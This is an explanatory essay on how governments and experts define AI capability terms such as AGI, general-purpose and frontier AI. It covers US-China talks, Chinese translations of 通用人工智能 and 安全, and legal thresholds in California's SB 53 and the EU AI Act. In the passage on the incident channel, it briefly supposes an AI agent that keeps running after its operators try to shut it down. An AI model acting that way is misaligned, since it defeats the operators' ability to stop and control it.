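# Glossaries and shared definitions of AI capability terms in international dialogue

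## What a shared AI vocabulary is for

Governments now negotiate about artificial intelligence, so they need words for how capable an AI system is. Most of those words, such as "narrow AI", "frontier AI" and "artificial general intelligence", came from researchers and companies. They had no fixed meaning when officials began using them in speeches, laws and joint statements, often in several languages at once. A shared vocabulary is an attempt to give these terms common meanings. It can be a glossary, an agreed definition, a technical standard or a scale of capability levels.

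In talks, a shared AI vocabulary helps delegations tell whether they disagree about substance or only about what a word means, though it does not reconcile opposed interests. Definitions matter more in a text that carries obligations, because they determine which systems the obligations cover.

### Terms for what AI can do

Narrow AI is AI for a defined task or a small set of tasks, such as filtering spam. General-purpose AI can do many different tasks competently, though not necessarily as well as people. Frontier AI is the most capable AI at a given time. Some people identify it by comparing models with one another, others by a fixed threshold such as the amount of computation used in training. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities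 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

People dispute all of these boundaries. There is no agreed number of tasks a system must handle before it stops being narrow. The frontier moves with each release, so a model can belong to it one year and not the next. For AGI, people disagree about which tasks count, which people set the standard, and how to check whether a system meets it.

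The terms are also easy to confuse. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, includes an essay by Lu Chuanying that contrasts narrow AI with AGI. The essay describes AGI as a "general-purpose intelligent system" that can learn, reason and adapt across domains. A reader who knows "general-purpose AI" as the weaker term could take this for a description of the chatbots already on sale, but Lu means a future technology whose arrival nobody can date.

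### How talks go wrong over a word

Two sides can use the same word for different things. Most AI developers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system beyond human ability, while the US government has used it since September 2026 to mean AI in general. Two sides can also use different words for the same thing. That same month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, while Chinese state media announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Or one side may have no established term. If a negotiator brings up "frontier AI" with a delegation whose language has no settled equivalent, the interpreter has to coin one on the spot.

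A shared word with two meanings is probably the worst of these problems, because both delegations recognize the term and see no reason to ask what the other means by it. An unfamiliar term prompts delegates to ask, and they notice a missing one when the interpreter hesitates. Using two words for one thing mostly wastes time, though it can also make delegations appear to disagree when they don't.

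A misunderstanding over terms could do far more damage in a crisis than at a seminar. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that governments may increasingly read AI system failures as hostile intent, since malfunction, unintended escalation and deliberate attack are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose one government warns another of an "SI (superintelligence) incident". The sender may mean a faulty software agent, but an official who takes "superintelligence" in its older sense would picture a system beyond human control.

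### Describing, stipulating and measuring

Much confusion about glossaries comes from treating descriptions of usage and stipulations as the same kind of statement. Giella's gloss on "superintelligence" describes how people use the word, so it would be false if people did not use it that way. In a stipulation, someone with the standing to do so decides what a word will mean from now on. On 29 September 2026, President Trump did this with an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A stipulation cannot be false, but people can ignore it. Giella found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December, although Trump had called anyone who did not use the new term "the enemy".

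An official who must decide whether a term applies to a particular system needs an operational definition, which states the test or measurement that decides the matter, rather than a description or a bare stipulation. Examples are "a model trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations" and "a model that scores above a stated mark on a stated exam". Two officials who distrust each other can both apply such a rule and should get the same answer. But the measurement may miss what people care about, since a model just under the threshold can be more dangerous than one just over it.

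The American order shows that a government can adopt a term before defining it. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies received the new term at once, while the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that the existing legal definitions did not change in the meantime, which left anyone running a compliance program with a new official term and the old legal one. The 60 days ended on 28 November, and a week later Giella was still reporting confusion about what the new term meant.

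Governments, experts and standards bodies have tried four methods of dealing with differences like these:

- In a parallel glossary, each side defines the same terms in its own way and publishes the result beside the other's. Nobody has to give up a meaning.
- A joint definition is one wording that two or more parties accept.
- Technical standards also fix a single wording, but standards bodies write it, and companies and regulators can then adopt it by reference.
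- A capability scale drops the yes-or-no label and rates a system on ordered levels. If each level comes with a test, the scale is an operational definition with several cut-off points.

Negotiators sometimes leave a word vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can sign the same text, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. A precise definition of that word can lead some of those parties to reject the text.

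### Track I and Track II

Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks bring together experts and former officials who hold no government post. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, a Washington research institute, R. David Edelman of MIT says Track II participants can explore ideas for overlapping policies, though not the policies themselves. He says governments have "total deniability" about the outcome and can pick up some of it or walk away. Edelman, who has worked in government, adds that serving officials lack the time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies. He hopes Track II gives governments better ideas than they would otherwise have, but doesn't claim that it has special access.

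Glossary work suits Track II dialogue well because it is slow and needs specialists, and because a participant who proposes a meaning for "AGI" there commits no government to it. Brookings and Tsinghua have run such a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. By June 2026 it had held 14 rounds, and each side had published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. Track II participants cannot put a definition into force, so officials would have to adopt the terms before they could govern an alert system or a joint commitment.

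### The official talks of 2024 and 2026

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same Tsinghua center, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that the delegations discussed AI's risks, global governance and matters of mutual concern, and that the meeting made AI a standing item in dialogue between the two governments. In the Brookings podcast, however, Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, calls the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, and says that both sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve.

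MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) offer a more concrete reason in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Like Hass, they do not blame vocabulary. A glossary would not have resolved the "different expectations", because it would not have changed who attended or what their governments had sent them to say.

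Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that no second meeting followed for more than two years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a standing item. The two countries did reach one understanding in the interval, when Biden and President Xi Jinping both affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, each side already held this position for its own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such a statement needs very little shared terminology, because it concerns who decides and holds whether the AI that advises them is narrow or general.

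Official dialogue returned to the agenda in May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue". American observers disagreed about what the dialogue should do. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with no bargaining. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who hoped for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who thought the governments might define red lines for things like AI-enabled cyber operations.

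How much definitions matter depends on what the dialogue becomes. Engineers comparing test methods can ask each other what a term means, but a red line needs a definition that each side can apply alone, under pressure, and expect the other to apply in the same way.

Xiao wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda by early September, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Xiao suggested organizing the talks around three groups of risks from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. A shared classification of risks, rather than capabilities, would let the two sides start work without first agreeing on what counts as AGI. Xiao also judged the main obstacles to be "less technical than political".

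According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations. Xi met Trump at the White House the same day and said that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and that they should keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). The visit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the two sides agreed on further talks and a channel for reporting incidents.

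The two governments' versions of that agreement differ in wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarizes the White House account, in which both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, doesn't mention a change of name.

| | White House, as reported by Berkowitz | Xinhua |
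|---|---|---|
| The technology | super intelligence (SI) | artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Subject of the talks | risks and benefits related to SI | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Communication channel | for SI incidents | for AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |

The substance matches line by line, so the two terms seem to mean the same thing. Xinhua, China's state news agency, did not use the American term, but that does not show that Beijing rejected it. Chinese readers could see both terms in Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state agency. It gives the White House term as 超级智能 ("super intelligence") and then reports Xi's remarks to Trump with the ordinary 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). Sputnik also translated "by November" as 11月前, "before November". Taken literally, that puts the next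 meeting in October at the latest, whereas Xinhua's readers would have expected it in November.

Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to reduce dangers that both countries face and to keep the two sides from misunderstanding each other. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A glossary also serves to prevent misunderstanding, and this speech is the closest an official came to giving the talks that purpose, though nothing in it suggests that Bessent had terminology in mind.

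The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether the separate November round of the dialogue took place. A fourth summit was due at the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

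None of these accounts, from 2024 or 2026, lists definitions among the subjects of the official talks. The nearest thing is the change of name in September, which did not supply a definition. Trump said, according to BigGo Finance, that the two presidents discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into what exactly it means. The incident channel has a similar but more practical gap, since in September Berkowitz could not say what kind of incident would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the threshold was still unclear two days before the Shenzhen meeting and that there was no public statement on who would staff the channel.

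## What "AGI" and "narrow AI" mean in English and in Chinese

How China views AGI is a recurring question when Chinese, American and European experts meet to discuss AI, according to *What is AGI*, a Geopolitechs newsletter post by a regular participant in such meetings. The question is hard to answer partly because "AGI" has several meanings in English, and partly because the usual Chinese translation also has a weaker sense. A Chinese official can therefore endorse the Chinese term without endorsing anything that an American engineer would call AGI.

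### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes it as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

These definitions cover different tasks. Much economically valuable work is physical, such as nursing, cooking and laying bricks, so a system might need a body, or at least control of robots, to meet a literal reading of OpenAI's definition. Google DeepMind's definition covers only cognitive tasks, but these include some that nobody pays for, such as learning a board game from a friend.

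OpenAI's definition also sets a higher bar than Google DeepMind's. If a system did nearly all office and scientific work as well as the people who do it now, but no better, Google DeepMind could call it AGI. OpenAI could not, because its charter requires AGI to outperform people. The charter also requires autonomy, which Google DeepMind's wording leaves out, so a system that answered every question brilliantly but needed a person to set each step would not meet OpenAI's definition.

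In the same charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. Someone who uses Google DeepMind's definition of AGI would probably expect that promise to take effect earlier than someone who uses OpenAI's.

Still, both companies measure the machine against people, though neither specifies which people. Google DeepMind researchers have tried to fill that gap with a scale of levels. "Narrow AI" has caused much less argument. An ISO/IEC standard has entries for both narrow and general AI.

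### 通用人工智能 and 专用人工智能

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters are the ordinary word for artificial intelligence. The first two, 通用, mean "general" or "for general use", as in 通用汽车, General Motors. The opposite is 专用 (*zhuanyong*), "for a special use", as in 公交专用道, a bus lane. Specialized AI is therefore 专用人工智能, the closest Chinese equivalent of "narrow AI".

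The Chinese adjectives, 通用 ("general-purpose") and 专用 ("special-purpose"), both contain the character 用, "use". They classify AI systems by what people can use them for, while the English terms suggest the breadth of a mind. "Narrow" also sounds like a shortcoming, but 专用 does not, because it describes something meant for a particular use, such as a bus lane.

The natural Chinese translation of "general-purpose AI" is also 通用人工智能, the same term used for AGI. An American delegate who says that general-purpose AI is not yet AGI may therefore be translated as saying that 通用人工智能 is not yet 通用人工智能. A good interpreter would notice and clarify, for example by adding 通用目的 ("general purpose") to the weaker term or the Latin letters "AGI" to the stronger one. A translator working from Chinese into English has to choose one of the two English terms for 通用人工智能, and the English reader does not see that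 there was a choice.

Chinese speakers who want the American concept can use the Latin letters. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, declared in an otherwise Chinese sentence that "AGI" was a certainty and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) the ultimate goal. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, quotes his statement.

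### Why CSET chose "general purpose AI"

In January 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated an interview with Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The translator renders 通用人工智能 as "general purpose artificial intelligence", mostly shortened to "general AI", and a footnote to Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why. CSET accepts that "AGI" is also a possible translation, but it chose the weaker term because Chinese writers who use 通用人工智能 "are usually referring to a broadly capable form of AI", whereas "AGI" implies AI that resembles human cognition.

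The footnote refers readers to a longer argument by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) in *China's Advanced AI Research*, also from CSET. Part of their argument is that the English term "AGI" has become so entangled with human traits, such as consciousness and morality, that analysts who look for it may overlook research in countries less attached to the human model. Typical definitions in the literature refer to any intellectual task that a human can learn, and proposed tests such as the Robot College Student Test also use a person as the standard.

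The difference is also partly grammatical. In "artificial general intelligence", "general" modifies "intelligence", and psychologists developed the idea of "general intelligence" to describe people. In Chinese, 通用 ("general") comes before the whole term for artificial intelligence, so the phrase describes AI of a general kind, not necessarily linked to human minds. Swapping the adjectives to match the English order gives 人工通用智能, but Hannas and colleagues found that form far less common and hope it does not catch on.

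Finally, they examined hundreds of Chinese documents and found that the use of 通用人工智能 was consistent with a general search for more broadly capable AI, which might turn out to be below, comparable to or above human level.

Usage is much stronger evidence than word order, because people learn what a term refers to from how others use it. Hannas and colleagues themselves call "artificial general intelligence" a recognized translation. Their documents date from before ChatGPT, but some later usage fits their reading even better. In an April 2025 slide deck on the state of the 通用人工智能 "industry", CCID (2025), a Chinese institute that studies the electronics and information industry, uses the market for large language models to show the industry's size. This would make little sense if the term meant AGI, because CCID's readers did not think AGI existed.

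CSET's rule may be right about most Chinese writers, but it does not fit Zhu, whose words the footnote explains. In Yuan's interview, he lists three characteristics of general AI: it can complete unlimited tasks, it notices for itself what needs doing, and its own values drive its decisions. He says its "expression spaces" should be equivalent to those of humans, and he tests for it with the Tong Test, which he modeled on developmental tests for infants. In the conversation with the broadcaster CGTN that Geopolitechs reproduces, Zhu speaks of "AGI" and calls Tongtong, a simulated child, the first AGI agent. Tongtong started in a small room with toys and now solves problems in a virtual town.

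A more official definition of 通用人工智能 doesn't mention humans. In 2023, the state-run *Economic Daily* defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organization GovAI. Heide also lists a third English translation, "general artificial intelligence", which keeps more of the Chinese term's ambiguity.

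| Definition | Tasks | Comparison with people | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms them | Required |
| Google DeepMind | Most cognitive tasks | At least matches them | Not mentioned |
| *Economic Daily*, cited by Heide | "Universality" | None | Required |
| Zhu, interviewed by Yuan | Unlimited | Equivalent range of expression | Finds its own tasks |

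A system could meet the *Economic Daily*'s definition and no other in this table. The two Chinese definitions differ from each other more than the two American ones do, so there may be no single Chinese meaning of the term. Geopolitechs makes a similar point about companies, which often have no single internal definition of AGI, so an executive's remarks may reflect only a personal view.

### One phrase from the 2026 five-year plan

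China's legislature approved the country's 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan sets national priorities up to 2030. A passage on AI models and algorithms includes these twelve characters:

探索通用人工智能发展路径

探索 is "explore", 发展 is "development" and 路径 is "path" or "paths", since Chinese nouns have no plural. That leaves two translations:

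- "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence"
- "explore development paths for general-purpose AI"

A foreign reader of the "artificial general intelligence" version would conclude that the Chinese state has adopted the same goal as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That reader might also expect a national program to follow, because a five-year plan guides spending by ministries and provinces. An American official could use the sentence to argue for tighter chip controls or urgent talks.

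A reader of the "general-purpose AI" version would think the government wants versatile software for its factories and hospitals. Chinese companies already sell such software, so the same official would probably find nothing notable in this.

Both readings appeared in print within weeks. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short comments published by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, the analyst Paul Triolo wrote that the plan would even "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan, a writer and editor, translated the goal as "general-purpose AI" and explained that "general" in the Chinese term refers to the tool's uses. She then discussed the phrase as a modest mention of AGI anyway, which shows that the distinction is hard to maintain even for a writer who has just explained it.

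The consultancy Trivium China used the neutral wording "general artificial intelligence" in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, but the same sentence calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. An earlier Trivium China note, *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), connected the reference with an ongoing debate about Beijing among US policymakers, for whom the race to AGI has become a driving force of technology policy. The Congressional Research Service's April briefing on the plan mentions neither AGI nor general AI, so members of Congress who relied on it would not have known about the reference under debate. Under the heading of artificial intelligence, the briefing lists robotics, intelligent vehicles, drones, machinery and brain-computer interfaces.

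The surrounding text helps a little. The plan's next sentence calls for developing 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) and 行业专用模型 (industry-specific models) together. 通用 clearly means "general-purpose" there, which favors the weaker translation of the disputed phrase. But the verbs favor the stronger one. The plan calls for promoting general-purpose models, which exist, but only for exploring paths to 通用人工智能, which suggests that the term refers to something further off.

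The wording also has a precedent. Johnson reports that in 2023 the Beijing city government wrote of 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths" to general AI, through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Embodied systems act through a robot or a simulated body. The national plan likewise mentions embodied intelligence just before the disputed phrase, and it lists a brain-inspired general intelligence system among its frontier science projects. So the drafters probably meant something beyond today's large models, but we can't tell from the passage whether they meant something that equals or outperforms people.

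The verb "explore" limits what a reader can infer under either translation. Trivium China takes it as a hedge, reflecting doubt that ever larger models are the only route to more general AI, and possibly reluctance to tie national strategy to a contested concept. Costigan infers that officials see general AI as a longer-term goal, because the government's work report for 2026, which covers one year, left it out. In the same forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, so this passage is a very small part of what the plan says about AI.

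### The same words in 2017 and 2023

Whether Trivium China's "first explicit reference" was really the first depends on what one counts. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). That plan already contains the characters 通用人工智能, in an item on "data-driven" mathematical models and theory for general AI. Johnson quotes the item as evidence that AGI was a long-term research goal from the outset, but writes two pages later that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term by name. Heide is more accurate in observing that the 2017 plan and later documents "rarely mention general systems".

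In late April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, used the term in a readout, the official summary of a meeting. Heide translates the sentence as a call to attach importance to developing general artificial intelligence, build an innovation ecosystem and attach importance to preventing risks. It was the first Politburo readout to promote general AI.

The 2017 and 2023 documents use the same term, 通用人工智能, but its political standing rose between them. In the 2017 document, it is a topic for mathematicians. In the 2023 document, the country's top leaders tell officials to take its development seriously. Within weeks, the Beijing city government followed with measures on computing power, training data and algorithms.

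The term had probably come to refer to something different as well. No chatbot in 2017 could write an essay and debug a program, so general AI of any kind was a distant prospect. The Politburo met five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the Beijing measures treat general AI and large models more or less as one subject. Translating the Politburo's term as "AGI" would mean that the leadership was endorsing a future technology, while "general-purpose AI" would mean that it was responding to a newly released product. The general-purpose reading seems more likely, given the timing.

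### Does Beijing pursue AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the idea of a race between the United States and China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) and found little evidence of a state-led Chinese effort to build AGI. Johnson argued the opposite in October 2025, calling AGI a top priority of the Party's technology planning. In Johnson's view, spreading AI through the economy and pushing for breakthroughs are parts of the same strategy, so the emphasis on applications does not show indifference to AGI.

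Johnson's evidence includes the founding of BIGAI in 2020 with support from two ministries, the Beijing measures of 2023, competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, a software center at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Shanghai program of April 2025. All of these involve 通用人工智能, which Johnson translates as AGI, but some of them look quite different if the term is translated as "general-purpose AI". The Anhui event, for example, was a competition for innovative applications of 通用人工智能, and more than 300 teams took part. The organizers must have meant general-purpose AI, because AGI does not exist yet and teams could not have entered applications of it.

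Other items Johnson cites do not contain the term. He treats a June 2025 industry ministry meeting about 通用大模型 ("general large models") as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. He also quotes phrases about agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy" from the State Council's August 2025 "AI+" policy and calls them "AGI-adjacent".

BIGAI's work counts as research into human-like general intelligence however the Chinese term is translated, because its task, as Johnson describes it, is to build agents with human core cognitive abilities. The same is true of the brain-inspired parts of the Beijing and Shanghai programs. The Chinese state therefore supports some research of this kind, but that falls well short of making it the center of national strategy. This support is also compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding, since a government can fund an institute without leading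 a race.

In *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, Lu (2026), writing from Shanghai, describes the American path as "model-centric", with AGI as the ultimate goal and a few large companies doing most of the work. Lu calls China's a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state coordinates computing networks, data and applications so that capabilities spread through the economy. Lu warns that the American path could lock in one technical approach, and that the Chinese path has rising coordination costs and breakthroughs that can't be scheduled.

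In June 2026, three months after the five-year plan, Lu also wrote that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". This is true if 通用人工智能 means general-purpose AI and false if it means AGI. If it is true, Lu and Trivium China disagree about a translation, although they appear to disagree about a fact. Lu's own use of "AGI" shifts from a hypothetical system that learns across domains to a "foundational capability" for the national development system, which sounds much more like general-purpose AI.

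A careful translator can establish whether a document contains the term, whether earlier documents also used it, and sometimes, as with the Anhui competition, that only one reading makes sense. Establishing intentions requires other evidence, such as a budget for a named program, computing power reserved for it, or official milestones that compare a system with people. Johnson cites provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars but no national budget for AGI.

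Some spending would not help decide the matter. The five-year plan provides for a national computing network, which could serve a search for AGI or ordinary business software. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees its purpose as getting more work out of hardware that China already has. Hannas and colleagues took a more useful approach in 2022, because what a laboratory builds and tests is easier to interpret than its name. They described the research of some 30 Chinese organizations and proposed a permanent system to monitor it.

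Without that kind of evidence, people guess. Geopolitechs describes an "information vacuum" in which Americans debate AGI almost daily but hear little about it from Chinese officials, and sometimes wonder whether China is hiding a "Manhattan Project–style" initiative.

### Anquan: safety and security

Chinese has one common word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". In English-language AI policy, safety is usually about harm from a system that malfunctions or escapes control, while security is about people stealing, attacking or misusing a system, and often about threats to the state. The two overlap, but they tend to involve different experts and ministries.

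Translators render 安全 as "safety" or "security" case by case. In Heide's post, Xi calls for better "AI safety governance", while Beijing requires "security assessments" for models that can influence public opinion at scale. Both phrases use 安全 in Chinese. Few American safety researchers would consider public opinion part of their field, but a Chinese official can regard it as a central case of 安全.

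In her comments for DigiChina, Mei Danowski, a consultant who writes on Chinese cybersecurity, uses both "secure and reliable" and "safe and reliable" for the same class of products. She explains that the policy on these products aims to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. An American company that offered to prove its product safe with a test would have missed part of the point, because the policy also concerns where the product comes from.

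The ambiguity can also affect how much goodwill a reader sees. Johnson quotes the formula "safe, reliable, and controllable" and takes it to mean that the Party's internal security priorities will shape advanced AI. An engineer who works on keeping AI under human control could read the same words as a promise to do that. Both readings may be right, since the Chinese phrase can carry both meanings.

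In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which signaled a change of emphasis in English. Both names are usually translated as 人工智能安全研究所, because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese reporter therefore has to use a rarer word or explain the difference.

人工智能安全 can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security", so a government invited to discuss it in talks about highly capable systems cannot tell from the term whether to send engineers who test models or officials who deal with cyberattacks. A Chinese ministry may read an American proposal for cooperation on "AI safety" as one on AI security, which sounds more sensitive and may go to a different department. Negotiators can add a qualifier, as Chinese engineers do when they write 功能安全 for "functional safety" and 网络安全 for "cybersecurity".

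A qualifier will not be enough to define "incident" for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. 安全事件 is the ordinary Chinese term for a security incident such as a network breach, but it could just as well describe an accident with no attacker. The two governments could avoid the term by listing the events that call for a message, such as the theft of a model or an agent that keeps running after its operators try to shut it down.

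## How laws and declarations define frontier and general-purpose AI

Officials who enforce a law need to know which AI models it covers, even if readers still disagree about what 通用人工智能 means. In two international texts of 2023, diplomats defined frontier AI by comparison with other models, so older models eventually stop qualifying. California's legislators set a fixed threshold of training computation, so every model that meets it stays in the class as new ones are added.

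### Frontier AI as the best of its time

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a statement about AI risks. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration defines the frontier of AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

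"Today's" could mean the day of reading, in which case a model stays at the frontier until rivals overtake it. It could also mean the day of the summit, in which case the threshold has been fixed since November 2023 and many models now well behind the leaders exceed it. The first interpretation fits the word "frontier" better, but the text doesn't specify a test or who would apply it. The ambiguity matters little for the Declaration itself, which puts no legal duty on any developer.

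The Declaration also counts "relevant specific narrow AI" as frontier AI if it could cause harm and is just as capable. The British government's definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons at the time of the summit, mentions only general-purpose models. A system that only designs toxins could therefore be frontier AI under the Declaration but not under the British definition. Officials from two signatory countries could list different systems as frontier AI without realizing why, especially if one of them assumes narrow AI can't be frontier AI.

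The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, also described advanced AI by comparison in 2023. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offers voluntary guidance to developers of "the most advanced AI systems". These include the most advanced foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. That description could fit three companies or thirty, and because the code is voluntary, each company can decide whether the code applies to it.

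According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7 will update the Hiroshima documents as the technology develops. The definition hardly needs updating, because "most advanced" always refers to whichever systems lead at the time. But a company starting a training run cannot know whether the result will count as frontier AI, since that depends on what its competitors release in the meantime, so a regulator would have trouble fining anyone under such a rule.

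### Frontier AI as an amount of training

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The act, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The total includes operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

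A developer can apply this operational definition before training starts. Outsiders find it harder to apply because they can usually only estimate how much computation a company used.

As the price of computation falls, more developers can reach a fixed compute threshold. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $80 million and the price of computation halves every two years. Four years later the same run costs $20 million, and many more companies can afford it, though the resulting model may by then be unremarkable. SB 53 limits this effect by reserving its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

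A compute threshold also becomes more likely to miss dangerous models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. California's legislators warned in the act's opening findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must consider whether developers could tell in advance that a model would be covered, and whether other people could verify that it is. The definition is therefore meant to keep up with the frontier, but the department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature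 changes it.

### The EU's general-purpose models

The EU AI Act doesn't use "frontier" for its legal classes. It has a broad class of general-purpose AI models and, inside it, a smaller class of models with systemic risk. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, quote the definition of the broad class from Article 3(63). It has three main parts:

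- The developer trained the model on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, so people don't have to label examples.
- The model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".
- Other developers can integrate it into "a variety of downstream systems or applications".

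This wording does not specify how much generality counts as significant, so the developer of a speech model that transcribes, translates and summarizes could reasonably argue that the model meets the definition or that it does not.

Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the smaller class, models with systemic risk, if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. It defines them by comparison with the most advanced models, much as the Bletchley Declaration defines the frontier. The EU therefore combines a relative test with a fixed threshold that shifts the burden of proof to the provider. Under Article 52, a provider above the threshold can still argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, an option that SB 53 does not offer.

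### A model between the two lines

Take a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is five times the EU's line and half of California's.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Legal class | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Foundation model, but not a frontier model |
| Testing | The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No duty under SB 53 |
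| Risk assessment | The provider must assess systemic risks | No duty under SB 53 |
| Serious incidents | The provider must report them to the European AI Office "without undue delay" | SB 53 encourages a report but does not require one |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Article 55 sets the European duties, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can enforce them with fines.

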